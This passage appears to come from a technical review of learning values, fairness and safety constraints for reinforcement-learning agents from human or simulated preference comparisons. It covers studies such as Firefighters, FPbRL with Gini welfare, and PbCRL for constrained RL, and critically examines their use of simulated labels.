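Firefighters grew out of the work of Osman and colleagues, who want to use simulations to teach human trainees their fire service's values. They found no data on how firefighters' actions align with values, so they relied on specialists to define the values. Members of the service first discuss what a value means in practice, then translate it into behaviour that an observer could record. For teamwork, this might be passing on news about a victim by radio within a set time. Finally, a rule scores each action from −1 (worst alignment with the value) to 1 (best). Osman and colleagues say that agreeing on these definitions is a major difficulty. They consider it possible in principle to learn the definitions from behaviour or feedback, but more reasonable to ask experts directly when data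 are scarce.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a version with 1,200 states and seven actions, in which an agent fights a fire in a high-rise building. They use "proximity" to mean saving as many lives as possible, even under hard conditions, and "professionalism" to mean following good firefighting practice. The table gives some of the true rewards, with fire levels starting at 0 for no fire.

| Action | Situation | Professionalism | Proximity |
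|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate occupants | Moderate fire, building poorly known | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Contain the fire | Any fire | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attack the fire | Equipment ready | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Attack the fire | Equipment not ready | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Prepare equipment | Equipment not ready | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Study the building | Building poorly known | 1.0 | −0.5 |

If an action leaves the firefighter incapacitated, both rewards are −1.

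The rule for evacuation lowers professionalism by 0.2 for each level of fire, and by a further 0.1 if the firefighter knows the building well. Yet the paper describes poor knowledge of the building as a reason why evacuating may be unprofessional. The printed rule may contain an error. But if the program calculated its labels from that rule, the reward model would learn the error, and a test against the same rule would count this as a success.

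Roadworld uses 714 stretches of road from Shanghai's network. Its values are sustainability, comfort and efficiency, and their rewards on each stretch are the negatives of fuel use, a "comfort cost" and travel time, respectively. The comfort cost is higher on faster roads, so a primary road has 30 times the comfort cost of a residential street of the same length. A driver who dislikes frequent stops would define comfort differently.

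The reward model for Roadworld received the fuel, comfort cost and time for each stretch of road as inputs. These same quantities define the three values, so learning sustainability meant working out which input the labels depended on. This is much easier than learning what sustainability means from a description of a road.

### How well the method recovered the formulas

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues used 10,000 pairs of trajectories for training in Firefighters and 7,000 in Roadworld. They generated the trajectories by following a good policy but choosing a random action 80 percent of the time, so the data contained plenty of poor behaviour. They then checked whether the learned grounding and the true one ranked the trajectories in 1,000 random pairs the same way. They counted near-equal scores as ties and repeated the experiment ten times.

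In Firefighters, the two groundings agreed on 98.7 percent of pairs when all the weight was on proximity and on 99.5 percent when it was all on professionalism. Agreement for mixtures of the two values fell within the same range. In Roadworld, the groundings agreed on every pair for all ten sets of weights. The researchers attribute the difference to the context-dependent rules in Firefighters. For example, preparing equipment scores 0.5 for professionalism if the equipment isn't ready, but −1 if it is.

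These figures are less impressive than they look, because the program calculated every label from the true reward and no person compared any trajectories. Each label y therefore gave the exact difference in return between two trajectories, ln(y / (1 − y)). Firefighters has 8,400 combinations of state and action, so there were about as many labels as rewards to learn, and none of the labels contained any error.

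The tests show that the method can recover a formula someone has already written, given exact measurements of it. They don't show that people could provide labels of similar quality, or that people's answers would match the formula. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far the results carry over to real data, and their main aim for future work is to find a suitable real-world task.

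### Plain answers and real travellers

In their follow-up on societies of agents, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues replaced graded labels with a simple choice of one trajectory or a tie. They used a smaller version of Firefighters and a driving task with three values: achievement (reaching the destination), safety (respecting pedestrians) and comfort (avoiding bumpy roads). The labellers were again simulated, with 15 in Firefighters and 28 in the driving task.

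The table shows how often the learned alignment functions agreed with the labellers on comparisons held back from training. One method learned from a fixed set of answers, while the other also collected new answers about the agent's behaviour as it trained.

| Task | Value | Fixed answers | Asking during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighters | Professionalism | 86.0% | 96.7% |
| Firefighters | Proximity | 85.8% | 95.1% |
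| Driving | Achievement | 77.5% | 88.6% |
| Driving | Safety | 68.2% | 88.3% |
| Driving | Comfort | 62.8% | 74.8% |

Asking during training helped with every value. The learned function for comfort still got about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, even though all the labellers applied the same definition of comfort without error. The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the lower figures to plain labels alone.

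These percentages also test each value separately, so doubling every safety score would leave them unchanged but would alter the agent's choices between safety and comfort. The method gets some information about such trade-offs by also learning from the labellers' overall preferences. The scale in the driving task may also depend on a limit of −100 to 100 that the researchers put on learned rewards to avoid numerical overflow.

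An earlier study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), used real people's choices about train travel. In its dataset, 388 travellers in Switzerland each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that the values guiding these choices were time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. The learned grounding matched the labels perfectly for all three values.

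However, the researchers made the labels for each value themselves from the travel time, the price, the number of changes and the interval between trains. Nobody had asked the travellers which route was more comfortable. The researchers labelled a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In 28 percent of the pairs, one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, and they left the model free to rate either one as more comfortable.

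When the program fitted a single set of weights to all the travellers, it put 99 percent of the weight on comfort, and the result predicted 80.7 percent of their choices. The researchers suspect that this happened because they had left some pairs without comfort labels. The function called "comfort" had price and travel time among its inputs, so in those pairs it could use them to predict what people would choose. It would still agree with every comfort label while measuring something closer to overall preference. To keep a value's meaning separate from people's general preferences, a designer would need labels for the pairs in which the value is hard to judge, which a simple rule can't provide.

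### Does adding up scores assume a theory of ethics?

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues describe their model as fundamentally consequentialist, meaning it judges conduct by how much good it produces. Other ethical theories judge conduct by duties or character. According to Osman and colleagues, fire services combine all three in practice. Integrity is a virtue, following standard procedures is a duty, and saving the greatest number of lives is an outcome. A critic could object that summing scores imposes consequentialism on values that belong to other theories.

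The objection is easiest to see with a rule such as stopping at red lights. Suppose running a red light scores −1 for safety and crossing a junction carefully scores 0.1. A driver who runs one light and then crosses 20 junctions carefully scores 1 in total. A driver who runs no lights and crosses five junctions carefully scores 0.5. By this measure the first trip is safer, but someone who regards stopping at red lights as a duty would deny that careful driving afterwards makes up for running one.

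The researchers reply that the model doesn't have to reason as people do. They hypothesise that it can reproduce people's value judgements accurately enough, even if people reach those judgements by thinking about duties or character. They also cite psychological research suggesting that quick intuitions drive most moral judgements. They argue that a program needs some explicit representation of values, even if this simplifies them, and they plan to test the hypothesis in real situations.

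The reward for a step depends on the action as well as the state, which strengthens the reply. A reward function can penalise telling a lie regardless of what happens next. So the framework can represent some acts as bad in themselves, although the word "consequentialist" suggests otherwise.

A learned reward cannot easily express a rule that nothing can outweigh. Suppose a trajectory has 50 steps and ordinary rewards lie between −1 and 1. A trajectory that breaks the rule once and is otherwise perfect earns 49 minus the penalty, while the worst trajectory that keeps the rule earns −50. The penalty must therefore be more than 99 to ensure that keeping the rule always scores higher. The network in Firefighters can't produce a penalty that large, because it limits every reward to between −1 and 1. Graded labels wouldn't teach one either, since differences in total reward of 50 and 100 both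 give labels that a computer rounds to 1.

The framework also does not represent norms explicitly. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues instead include the effects of norms, such as the chance that someone detects and punishes a violation. Unless the reward also penalises the violation itself, an agent trained this way has no reason to follow a norm when it is unlikely to get caught.

A designer can test whether people judge a trip by adding up the good and bad in it. If labellers treat stopping at red lights as a duty, the model's predictions should fail on pairs in which one trip contains a single violation and a lot of careful driving. Pairs chosen at random may include few such cases, so a reward model could agree with labellers 99 percent of the time and still get most of these cases wrong. The designer would have to construct such pairs and ask people to compare them.

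## Can fairness be learned from comparisons?

When a program makes a series of decisions about people, "fair" can mean that everyone gets a reasonable share of the benefit, or that the program treats similar cases the same way. Suppose two nurses each ask for a day off for a wedding, and the scheduling program grants one request and refuses the other. Giving the nurse who was refused an extra free weekend might even out their shares, but the program would still have treated the same request differently.

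Siddique, Sinha and Cao (2023), in *Fairness in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, train agents on comparisons that reflect how evenly an agent shares out benefits. Their approach goes back to Weng (2019), whose *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* includes a principle called "equal treatment of equals". But Weng assumes the people are identical in every relevant way, so the principle only means that an outcome's score stays the same if two people swap what they get.

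Some tests that look like tests of equal treatment are also about how much each group gets. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) simulates a bank that lends to two groups with different credit scores, and measures fairness by the difference in the number of loans each group gets. To keep the numbers equal, the bank may have to accept one applicant and refuse another with the same credit score.

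To teach an agent equal treatment, a designer could show labellers two versions of the same month that differ only in whether two similar requests got the same answer. The labellers would have to decide which requests count as similar, for instance whether seniority matters. None of these studies collects such comparisons.

### Why one reward per step can fail

Suppose a program serves either A or B at each of two steps. A judge thinks it fairer to serve each of them once, and so prefers the sequences AB and BA to AA and BB. If the reward depends only on the current action, AB has a higher total reward than AA only if serving B is rewarded more than serving A, and a higher total than BB only if serving A is rewarded more than serving B. Both can't be true, so no reward of this kind can match the judge's preferences.

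Letting the reward depend on the time step as well doesn't help. The returns of AB and BA always add up to the same total as the returns of AA and BB, because each pair of sequences serves A once and B once at each step. So AB and BA can't both have higher returns than AA and BB.

If labellers compare each fair sequence with each unfair one equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A and B the same reward, so the agent earns no extra reward by taking turns.

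One solution is to record in the state whom the program served last. The reward model can then give 1 for serving the other person and 0 for serving the same one again, so AB and BA have a return of 1, and AA and BB have a return of 0.

Another solution is to keep a separate reward for each person and combine the totals at the end. Serving A earns (1, 0) and serving B earns (0, 1), so AB adds up to (1, 1) and AA to (2, 0). Scoring each sequence by the smaller total gives 1 for AB and 0 for AA. Adding the totals with fixed weights would not work, because that is equivalent to giving each action a single reward, which brings back the contradiction. *FairDICE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about weighted sums and fairness goals in general.

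Separate rewards fix the reward model, but at the second step the agent also needs a record of whom it served at the first. Without one, the best it can do is choose between A and B with equal probability at each step, which serves the same party twice (AA or BB) half the time. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds each party's total so far to the state.

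### How much of the past should count?

A judgement of fairness can also depend on when it is made. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of two plans for sending 80,000 vaccines to two countries. One plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months and then the same to country B. The other sends 10,000 a month to each country for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 under either plan, but the second plan seems fairer because early vaccines prevent more illness.

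If the score at the end of each month is the smaller country's total, in thousands, the first plan scores 0, 0, 20 and 40, and the second scores 10, 20, 30 and 40. A labeller who judges only the final totals would call it a tie, while one who checks every month would prefer the second plan. The designer has to tell labellers which judgement to make.

Alamdari and colleagues prove when finite memory is enough to track how each person is doing. The measure must take only finitely many values, and a machine with finitely many internal states must be able to work out its current value from the history. A record of who went last meets this condition, but a total that can grow forever does not, although a program that runs for only a month can store such a total.

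More memory means more states for the agent to learn about. To speed up learning, Alamdari and colleagues let the agent learn from imagined histories as well. After each real step, their program also calculates what would have happened if the past totals had been different. In a simulated shop that gave out one doughnut at a time to five customers, this produced fairer results than storing the totals alone. The program could calculate the imagined results because it had a formula for fairness. With a reward model fitted to comparisons, the accuracy of the imagined results would be limited by the model's predictions for histories no labeller had judged.

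Another option is to gradually forget past benefits. Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, multiply each person's remembered total by a number γₚ between 0 and 1 at every step, then add the new benefit. If nobody can gain more than 1 per step and γₚ is 0.9, a remembered total never exceeds 10, so two people's totals, rounded to whole units, have about 100 possible combinations. Without forgetting, there would be about 10,000 after 100 steps, and the number would keep growing.

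Discounting past gains also changes whom the program helps. Suppose Alice is alone for ten steps and gains 1 at each, and then Bob joins. A program that counts all past gains in full and always helps whoever has less will help only Bob for the next ten steps. With γₚ at 0.9, Alice's discounted total is 6.5 when Bob arrives and keeps shrinking, so Bob overtakes her after five steps and the program helps her again.

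Kumar and Yeoh cite psychological research in which people gave less weight to distant outcomes and forgave old wrongs more easily. They accept that perfect memory can be better where past inequality matters, as in education funding. The research doesn't give a value for γₚ, but comparisons could help find one. A designer could ask nurses to compare a schedule that makes up for last month's extra shifts with one that makes up for last year's.

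### The generalized Gini welfare function

A welfare function turns the benefits of everyone affected into a single score. The generalized Gini welfare function sorts the benefits from smallest to largest, multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results. Each weight is smaller than the one before, so the worst-off person always gets the largest. With weights of 2/3 and 1/3, two possible outcomes for two people score

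(6, 5): 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 6 = 5.33

(10, 2): 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 10 = 4.67.

The more even outcome wins, although its total is 11 and the other's is 12.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, choose this function because it has three properties:

- Efficiency: the score rises if one person gains and nobody loses.
- Impartiality: the score stays the same if two people swap benefits.
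- Equity: the score rises if some benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, as long as it is less than the gap between them. Moving 1 unit turns (10, 2) into (9, 3), which scores 5.

These properties don't determine the weights. (6, 5) wins only if the larger weight is above 4/7, or about 0.57. Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 have all three properties but still favour the uneven outcome, (10, 2).

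The weights don't matter when one outcome Lorenz-dominates the other, meaning that the worst-off person has at least as much, the two worst-off people together have at least as much, and so on, with more in at least one of these sums. The sums are 3 and 12 for (9, 3) and 2 and 12 for (10, 2), so (9, 3) dominates. For (6, 5) they are 5 and 11, so neither it nor (10, 2) dominates the other. In *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance*, Michailidis uses this test to find policies that share rewards equitably. In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2025) also learn a set of fair policies, because a policy trained for one fixed preference doesn't suit people with other preferences.

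A simpler rule would be to look only at the worst-off person and use the next worst-off to break ties. Weng objects that this rule prefers an outcome where everyone has 1 to an outcome where one person has 0 and everyone else has 100. With three people and Gini weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the first outcome scores 1 and the second scores 42.9.

All of this requires measuring benefits in units comparable between people. If B's benefit of 5 were worth 1 in A's units, B would be much worse off than the formula assumes.

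Weng tried the Gini function on a simulated road junction with eight lanes. The controller that minimised the average wait over all lanes got it down to 420.72 time steps. The one trained on the Gini function averaged 427.05, 1.5 percent more, but spread the waiting much more evenly. Weng measured the waits directly, so the experiment involved no comparisons.

### Training an agent on comparisons of fairness

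FPbRL, the 2023 method of Siddique and colleagues, combines the Gini function with learning from comparisons. The reward model assigns each party a reward at each step. A segment's score is the Gini function applied to the parties' total discounted rewards. These scores replace the returns in the Bradley–Terry formula. If the totals are (6, 5) and (10, 2), the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first segment 66 percent of the time. Using ordinary summed rewards, it would predict 27 percent.

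The policy then trains as usual with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Each update gives more weight to whoever is currently worst off. If A's expected return is 10 and B's is 2, raising B's return by 1 counts twice as much as raising A's by 1, and the weights swap if B overtakes A.

The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks:

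- Conservation: the agent manages two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat. It can introduce otters, control their numbers, fight poaching, combine half-measures of the last two or do nothing.
- Gathering: the agent collects gold, gems and stones on a five-by-five grid. Gold and gems are worth 1 each and stones 0.4.
- Traffic: the agent controls the lights at a junction and tries to reduce the waiting time on each of its four sides.

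Simulated labellers made all the comparisons. The researchers tested FPbRL against standard preference-based learning, which uses a single reward, and against PPO alone, averaging results over at least five training runs. FPbRL had the highest Gini score in all three tasks and the smallest spread between parties relative to their average, though with slightly longer total waiting times in the traffic task. The paper charts the scores but doesn't list the numbers.

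These results are weaker evidence for learning fairness than they may seem. The labels for FPbRL came from a Gini formula, and so did the measure of success. The standard preference-based method learned from labels based on summed rewards, so it had no information about which outcomes the formula favours. Giving both methods the same Gini-based labels would have shown how much the separate rewards contribute. The gathering task also has nobody to treat unfairly, so although an agent that collects equal amounts of gold and stones is balanced, most people wouldn't call it fair.

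Another problem is that labelling and policy training apply the Gini function to different quantities. Labelling applies it to each party's total in one segment, while training applies it to each party's expected return, which averages over many runs. Suppose an agent flips a coin once to choose A or B and serves the winner at both steps. Every run is AA or BB, and a labeller would prefer AB to either. But A and B are each served once on average, so the policy scores 1, the same as a policy that always takes turns. Scoring each run first and then averaging the scores would give 0.67.

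Siddique, Li and colleagues defend scoring expected returns, arguing that averaging the scores of separate runs can't guarantee fair treatment. Their view makes sense if the same people go through many runs, because luck then evens out. It also allows a coin toss to decide who gets something indivisible, and Siddique, Weng and Zimmer point out that randomising can be fairer than any fixed choice. But a nurse who gets every night shift this month may still find that unfair, even if the program was equally likely to pick someone else.

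Scoring expected returns also makes it hard to judge a single step on its own. Cousins, Asadi and colleagues (2024) find in *On Welfare-Centric Fair Reinforcement Learning* that whether an action is a mistake depends on the rest of the policy. For example, serving A is a mistake for an agent that always serves A, but not for one that serves A and B equally often.

The journal version, *Learning Fair Policies in Multi-Objective Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Sinha and Cao, 2026), adds simulated labellers who are short-sighted, deviate from the expected answer or give perturbed feedback, and reports that FPbRL still balanced efficiency and equity. These tests treat short-sightedness as a fault, but Kumar and Yeoh see giving less weight to the past as part of how people judge fairness. Which description is right depends on what the labellers mean by "fair", and tests with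 simulated labellers can't show that.

### Learning the benefits or learning the formula

In FPbRL, the designer chooses the Gini function and its weights before labelling starts. The comparisons are used only to learn how much each party gains at each step. So the designer decides what fairness means, whereas in a grounding, a value's meaning is supposed to come from people's judgements.

If real labellers had a different idea of fairness, training on their answers could distort the model's estimates of benefits. Suppose the true benefits are (6, 5) and (10, 2), and a labeller prefers the second outcome because its total is larger. With weights of 2/3 on the worse-off person and 1/3 on the better-off person, the reward model can fit this answer by raising its estimate of the worse-off person's benefit from 2 to 4. The second outcome then scores 6, compared with 5.33 for the first. The model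 now predicts the labeller's choice correctly, but the agent will treat someone who is doing badly as if they were doing fairly well.

The comparisons also can't show which reward belongs to which species, because swapping the otters' and the abalone's rewards at every step leaves every Gini score the same. This doesn't affect the choice of policy, but a designer who wants to know how the otters are doing would need other information.

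Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, study the opposite problem, in which the benefits are known and the program learns the formula from a decision-maker's comparisons. Their formulas are power means. With equal weights for two people who have benefits u and v, the score is

((uᵖ + vᵖ) / 2)^(1/p).

The number p determines how much inequality matters. At p = 1 the score is the average. As p approaches 0, the score ranks outcomes by the product of the benefits, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the smaller benefit. Someone who prefers (6, 5) to (10, 2) must have a p below about 0.66, if they answer without error. Comparing other pairs narrows the range further.

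If everyone's weight in the formula is known, the number of error-free comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of people. If the weights are unknown, it grows slightly faster than the number of people. Pardeshi and colleagues also prove that learning is possible when the decision-maker chooses less consistently between options that are close, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

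The researchers tested their method with data from WeBuildAI, a project with a non-profit that delivers donated food. The project had learned how each of 18 stakeholders, including donors, volunteers and recipients, would rate possible destinations for a donation. The ratings depended on features such as travel time, poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation, so they took some history into account. But the researchers picked the welfare formula themselves and simulated the comparisons. Their method recovered the weights more accurately with more data and less noise, though its estimates of p varied more when p was negative.

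The same comparisons may not be enough to learn both the benefits and the formula, because different combinations of the two can explain the same answers. A judge who prefers (6, 5) to (10, 2) may care about equality, or may simply add up benefits but think that each extra unit is worth less to someone who already has a lot. If the real benefits are the square roots of these numbers, the totals are 4.69 and 4.58, so a judge who only adds up benefits would still prefer (6, 5). A designer who wants to know which explanation is right has to measure the benefits separately, for example by asking the people affected.

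### How people judge fairness

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a large test with real people. Groups of four played an investment game in which one player had 10 coins per round and the other three had between 2 and 10 each. Players could keep their coins or put them into a shared fund, which grew by 60 percent before a rule divided it among them. Each group played ten rounds under one rule and ten under another, and then voted on which to play again, so each player in effect compared two trajectories.

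The researchers trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted, and then used reinforcement learning to design a rule that would win the networks' votes. New groups of people preferred this rule to each of three standard ones:

| Rival rule | How it pays out | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | In proportion to coins contributed | 60.8% |
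| Liberal egalitarian | By the share of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |

The learned rule mostly rewarded players for the share of their own coins they contributed, and returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half. At the highest level of inequality, votes did not reliably favour either the learned rule or the liberal egalitarian rule.

A Gini function of the payouts can't represent this preference. Swapping the payouts of a player who contributed everything and one who contributed nothing leaves the Gini score unchanged, because the score doesn't depend on who receives which payout. The voters seemed to care about something closer to equal treatment, with similar rewards for similar effort. A designer could include effort in the measure of benefit, but would first have to know that effort matters.

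The votes reflected more than players' sense of fairness. Players voted on which rule they wanted to play under again for money, so their own payouts and the size of the fund mattered too. *Deep mechanism design*, a later review, explains that when endowments are unequal, paying by contribution widens the gap between rich and poor players and puts off the poorer majority, while more equal payouts discourage the richest player from contributing. But self-interest alone doesn't explain the results in any simple way. A rule trained on simulated players who only maximised their own earnings paid mainly the three poorer players, who had most of the votes. It still won only 42.8 percent of the vote against the rule trained on human behaviour, because the richest player stopped contributing, which hurt everyone.

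*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (2025) measures perceived fairness directly. Participants worked with a robot and a teammate whom they believed to be human. In a questionnaire after each session, they rated how fair the robot had been in giving people the tasks they were best at, in giving them the tasks they preferred, and overall. They also said whether they agreed that each of these was a fair way to divide work. That last question would be useful in any study of this kind, because it shows whether labellers accept the designer's definition of fairness before anyone uses their answers to train an agent.

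Neither study trained an agent on people's answers to the question "Which of these two trajectories is fairer?" Researchers could test this directly by asking nurses, and people with no stake in the result, which of two schedules is fairer. The pairs would need to compare even outcomes with uneven ones that have larger totals, old imbalances with recent ones, and equal shares with equal treatment. The researchers could then fit a Gini function to some of the answers and see whether it predicts the rest.

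## Can safety be learned from comparisons?

A designer could learn a reward for safety and add it to the other rewards with a weight, as Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues did in their driving task. But with a weighted sum, any amount of risk becomes acceptable if the trip saves enough time. Research on safe agents therefore usually treats safety as a limit, so the agent should do its task as well as it can while keeping the risk below a set level.

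### A limit instead of a penalty

The usual mathematical model of safety is the constrained Markov decision process. It adds a cost function, which scores the harm or risk of each step, and a limit on the expected total cost. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected return among those that stay within the limit. A task can have several cost functions, each with its own limit.

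Suppose a delivery robot can take a fast route, with a reward of 10 and a cost of 30, or a slow one, with a reward of 4 and a cost of 10. If the limit on expected cost is 20, the best policy takes each route half the time, which gives an expected cost of 20 and an expected reward of 7.

No fixed penalty reliably produces this policy. If the designer subtracts λ times the cost from the reward, the fast route scores 10 − 30λ and the slow one 4 − 10λ, which are equal when λ is 0.3. With a smaller λ, the robot always takes the fast route and breaks the limit. With a larger one, it always takes the slow route and earns only 4. At 0.3, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so the penalised reward doesn't favour the right one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) lists constrained processes among the challenges to the idea that maximising a single reward can express any goal.

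Penalties are also hard to set. Roy and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90 percent of the time, staying off lava 99 percent of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99 percent of the time. They gave each requirement its own penalty and tried seven sizes for each. With only the marker requirement, the agent met it at every penalty size, and at many of them it also did its main task well. With the marker and lava requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that met both and did its main task well. With all three requirements, none of the 343 combinations did.

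The common alternative is to adjust the penalty during training. The algorithm maximises

expected return − λ × (expected cost − limit),

where λ is now called the Lagrange multiplier. After each round, the algorithm adds a small multiple of (expected cost − limit) to λ, but never lets λ fall below 0. If λ starts at 0, the robot takes the fast route and its cost is 10 over the limit. With a step size of 0.01, λ grows by 0.1 per round until it passes 0.3 and the robot switches to the slow route. The cost is now 10 under the limit, so λ falls again. It keeps moving back and forth around 0.3, and the robot uses both routes. The designer only has to choose the limit.

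However, this limit applies to an average. A robot that causes no harm on 19 trips and has a cost of 400 on the twentieth averages 20, so it meets the limit, although most people would probably expect more from a robot described as safe.

### Why the right ranking can give the wrong verdict

Someone still has to supply the cost function. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, point out that a self-driving car's cost function would have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and every other unsafe manoeuvre. People also differ about what counts as unsafe. Instead, we can show labellers two trips, ask which was safer, and fit the cost function to their answers. The Bradley–Terry model works as before, except that labellers now prefer the trajectory with the lower total cost. Labellers can also rate each trip on its own as safe or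 unsafe.

These answers can still leave the average cost badly wrong. Suppose a policy produces four trips equally often:

| | Trip A | Trip B | Trip C | Trip D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 5 | 10 | 15 | 90 | 30 |
| Learned cost | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 | 13.75 |

The true and learned costs rank the trips in the same order, and both put only D over the limit of 20. The learned costs are therefore consistent with every comparison and every safety label. But the policy's true expected cost is 30, which is over the limit, while its learned expected cost is only 13.75. The algorithm would lower the multiplier and train the agent to take more risks.

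In theory, we can estimate how far apart two trips are from how inconsistently labellers choose between them. But when the costs of C and D differ by 10, the Bradley–Terry model already gives a 99.995 percent chance of preferring C. No practical number of comparisons could distinguish a difference of 10 from a difference of 75.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) argue in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* that real costs often have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which most trips have a low cost and a few have a very high one. They attribute this to the way one accident leads to others. A robot that has just hit an obstacle is more likely to be in a dangerous position for the next few steps. They say a standard Bradley–Terry fit tends to produce a more symmetric distribution and so underestimates the average cost.

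### How PbCRL corrects the costs

Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, treats each safety label as one more comparison. They imagine a threshold trajectory whose true cost is exactly at the limit, and set its learned cost to 0. Calling a trajectory unsafe then means preferring the threshold trajectory to it. If a trajectory has a learned cost of 2, the Bradley–Terry formula gives an 88.1 percent chance that a labeller calls it unsafe. The threshold trajectory also fixes the zero point of the learned cost, which ordinary comparisons leave open. The designer doesn't need to know the limit as a number, because the agent only has to keep its expected learned cost at or below 0.

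To raise the learned costs of unsafe trips, the program subtracts a margin δ, which Li and colleagues call the dead zone, from the costs before calculating the probability. With δ at 1, a learned cost of 2 gives a probability of only 73.1 percent. If the labeller called the trip unsafe, the gradient is −0.269, compared with −0.119 without the dead zone, so the upward push on the cost is more than twice as strong. Li and colleagues prove that an unsafe trip's learned cost is always higher with the dead zone than without it, if training starts from the same point.

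The proof, which covers only the safety labels, shows that costs rise but not that they reach the right level. The labels for trip D would be the same whether its true cost was 25 or 90, so they can't determine the right margin. In a robot navigation task called Goal, with a cost limit of 20, the agent's true cost was 27.46 with a margin δ of 0.1, 18.50 with 1 and 16.49 with 2. The researchers could see which margin worked best because the simulator reported the true costs.

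PbCRL also has a variance term, which rewards the cost model for giving different trajectories different costs. If all the costs are nearly the same, the agent gets little information about what to avoid. The program subtracts from the loss a small weight times the variance of the learned costs, divided by a measure of how unpredictable the labels are. Removing this term on Goal hardly changed the final cost, but it lowered the final return from 23.4 to 20.7. The agent also learned more slowly, with a cost of 24.8 rather than 18.4 halfway through training. With ten times the chosen weight, the final return fell to 6.5.

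Finally, PbCRL recalibrates the margin as the agent's behaviour changes. It uses 18,000 labelled queries before the agent starts training and another 2,000 during training. For each new batch, it compares the share of trajectories with learned costs above 0 to the share labelled unsafe. If labellers mark 30 percent of the trajectories unsafe but only 20 percent have learned costs above 0, the margin should grow. On Goal, this second stage reduced the true cost from 22.70 to 18.50.

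Matching the share of unsafe trips doesn't correct for how bad they are, though. In the four-trip example, one trip in four exceeds the limit under both the true and the learned costs, so recalibration would not change the margin.

Learned costs can also be negative, which lets very safe trips offset dangerous ones. Three trips at −3 and one at 9 average 0, so they meet the learned limit. Labellers say which trips are unsafe, but nobody asks them how many unsafe trips they would accept or how bad those trips could be, so the scale of the learned costs determines both.

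### Results with simulated robots

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. In Goal, a robot has to reach a target without hitting obstacles. In Push, it moves a box to a target, and in Button, it presses the correct button while avoiding moving obstacles. Each collision adds a cost of 1. In the other three tasks, a robot runs or walks and incurs a cost of 1 for every time step above a speed limit. The table gives average true costs over five training runs.

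| Task | Limit | Trained on true costs | PbCRL | Standard Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 4.82 | 4.66 | 5.58 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 4.88 | 4.62 | 4.91 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5.03 | 4.85 | 5.89 |
| Goal | 20 | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 |
| Push | 35 | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 |
| Button | 40 | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 |

The standard method exceeded the limit on five of the six tasks. On the sixth, Walker2d, it stayed within the limit and had a higher return than PbCRL, so a plain Bradley–Terry fit doesn't always fail. On Button, its average learned cost was −0.51, so the agent met the learned limit even though its true cost was about 27 percent over the real limit.

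PbCRL's average cost was within the limit on every task, but on Button its cost varied by about 5.65 between runs, so some runs may have gone over the limit of 40. On Push, it also earned about a third less reward than the agent trained on true costs. When Li and colleagues set the same limit of 20 for all six tasks, PbCRL went slightly over it on two of them.

A designer who chose between the two cost models by how well they predicted labels could have picked the wrong one. On Button, the standard model predicted 82 percent of the labels correctly and PbCRL's model 80 percent, but the standard model produced the less safe agent.

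Setting a stricter limit is a simpler remedy. On Goal, Li and colleagues trained the standard method with limits of 18, 15 and 10 instead of 20. This reduced the true cost, but the balance between return and cost was worse than PbCRL's. They add that a designer who learns the limit from people's labels has no number to lower. The designer could still ask labellers to judge more strictly, though it would be hard to know how much more strictly.

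All these labels came from a program that knew the true costs, and PbCRL assumes that labels contain no errors. In a separate test, Li and colleagues added errors and measured the distance between the learned and true distributions of costs. With clean labels, the distance on Goal was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the standard method. With an error rate of 30 percent, it was 82.8 for PbCRL and 79.6 for the standard method, so PbCRL had lost its advantage. Rajaram and colleagues consider error rates of 5 to 38 percent realistic. On a driving task with a blocked road, the two methods were about equally close to the true distribution even with clean labels.

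### Separate questions about helpfulness and harm

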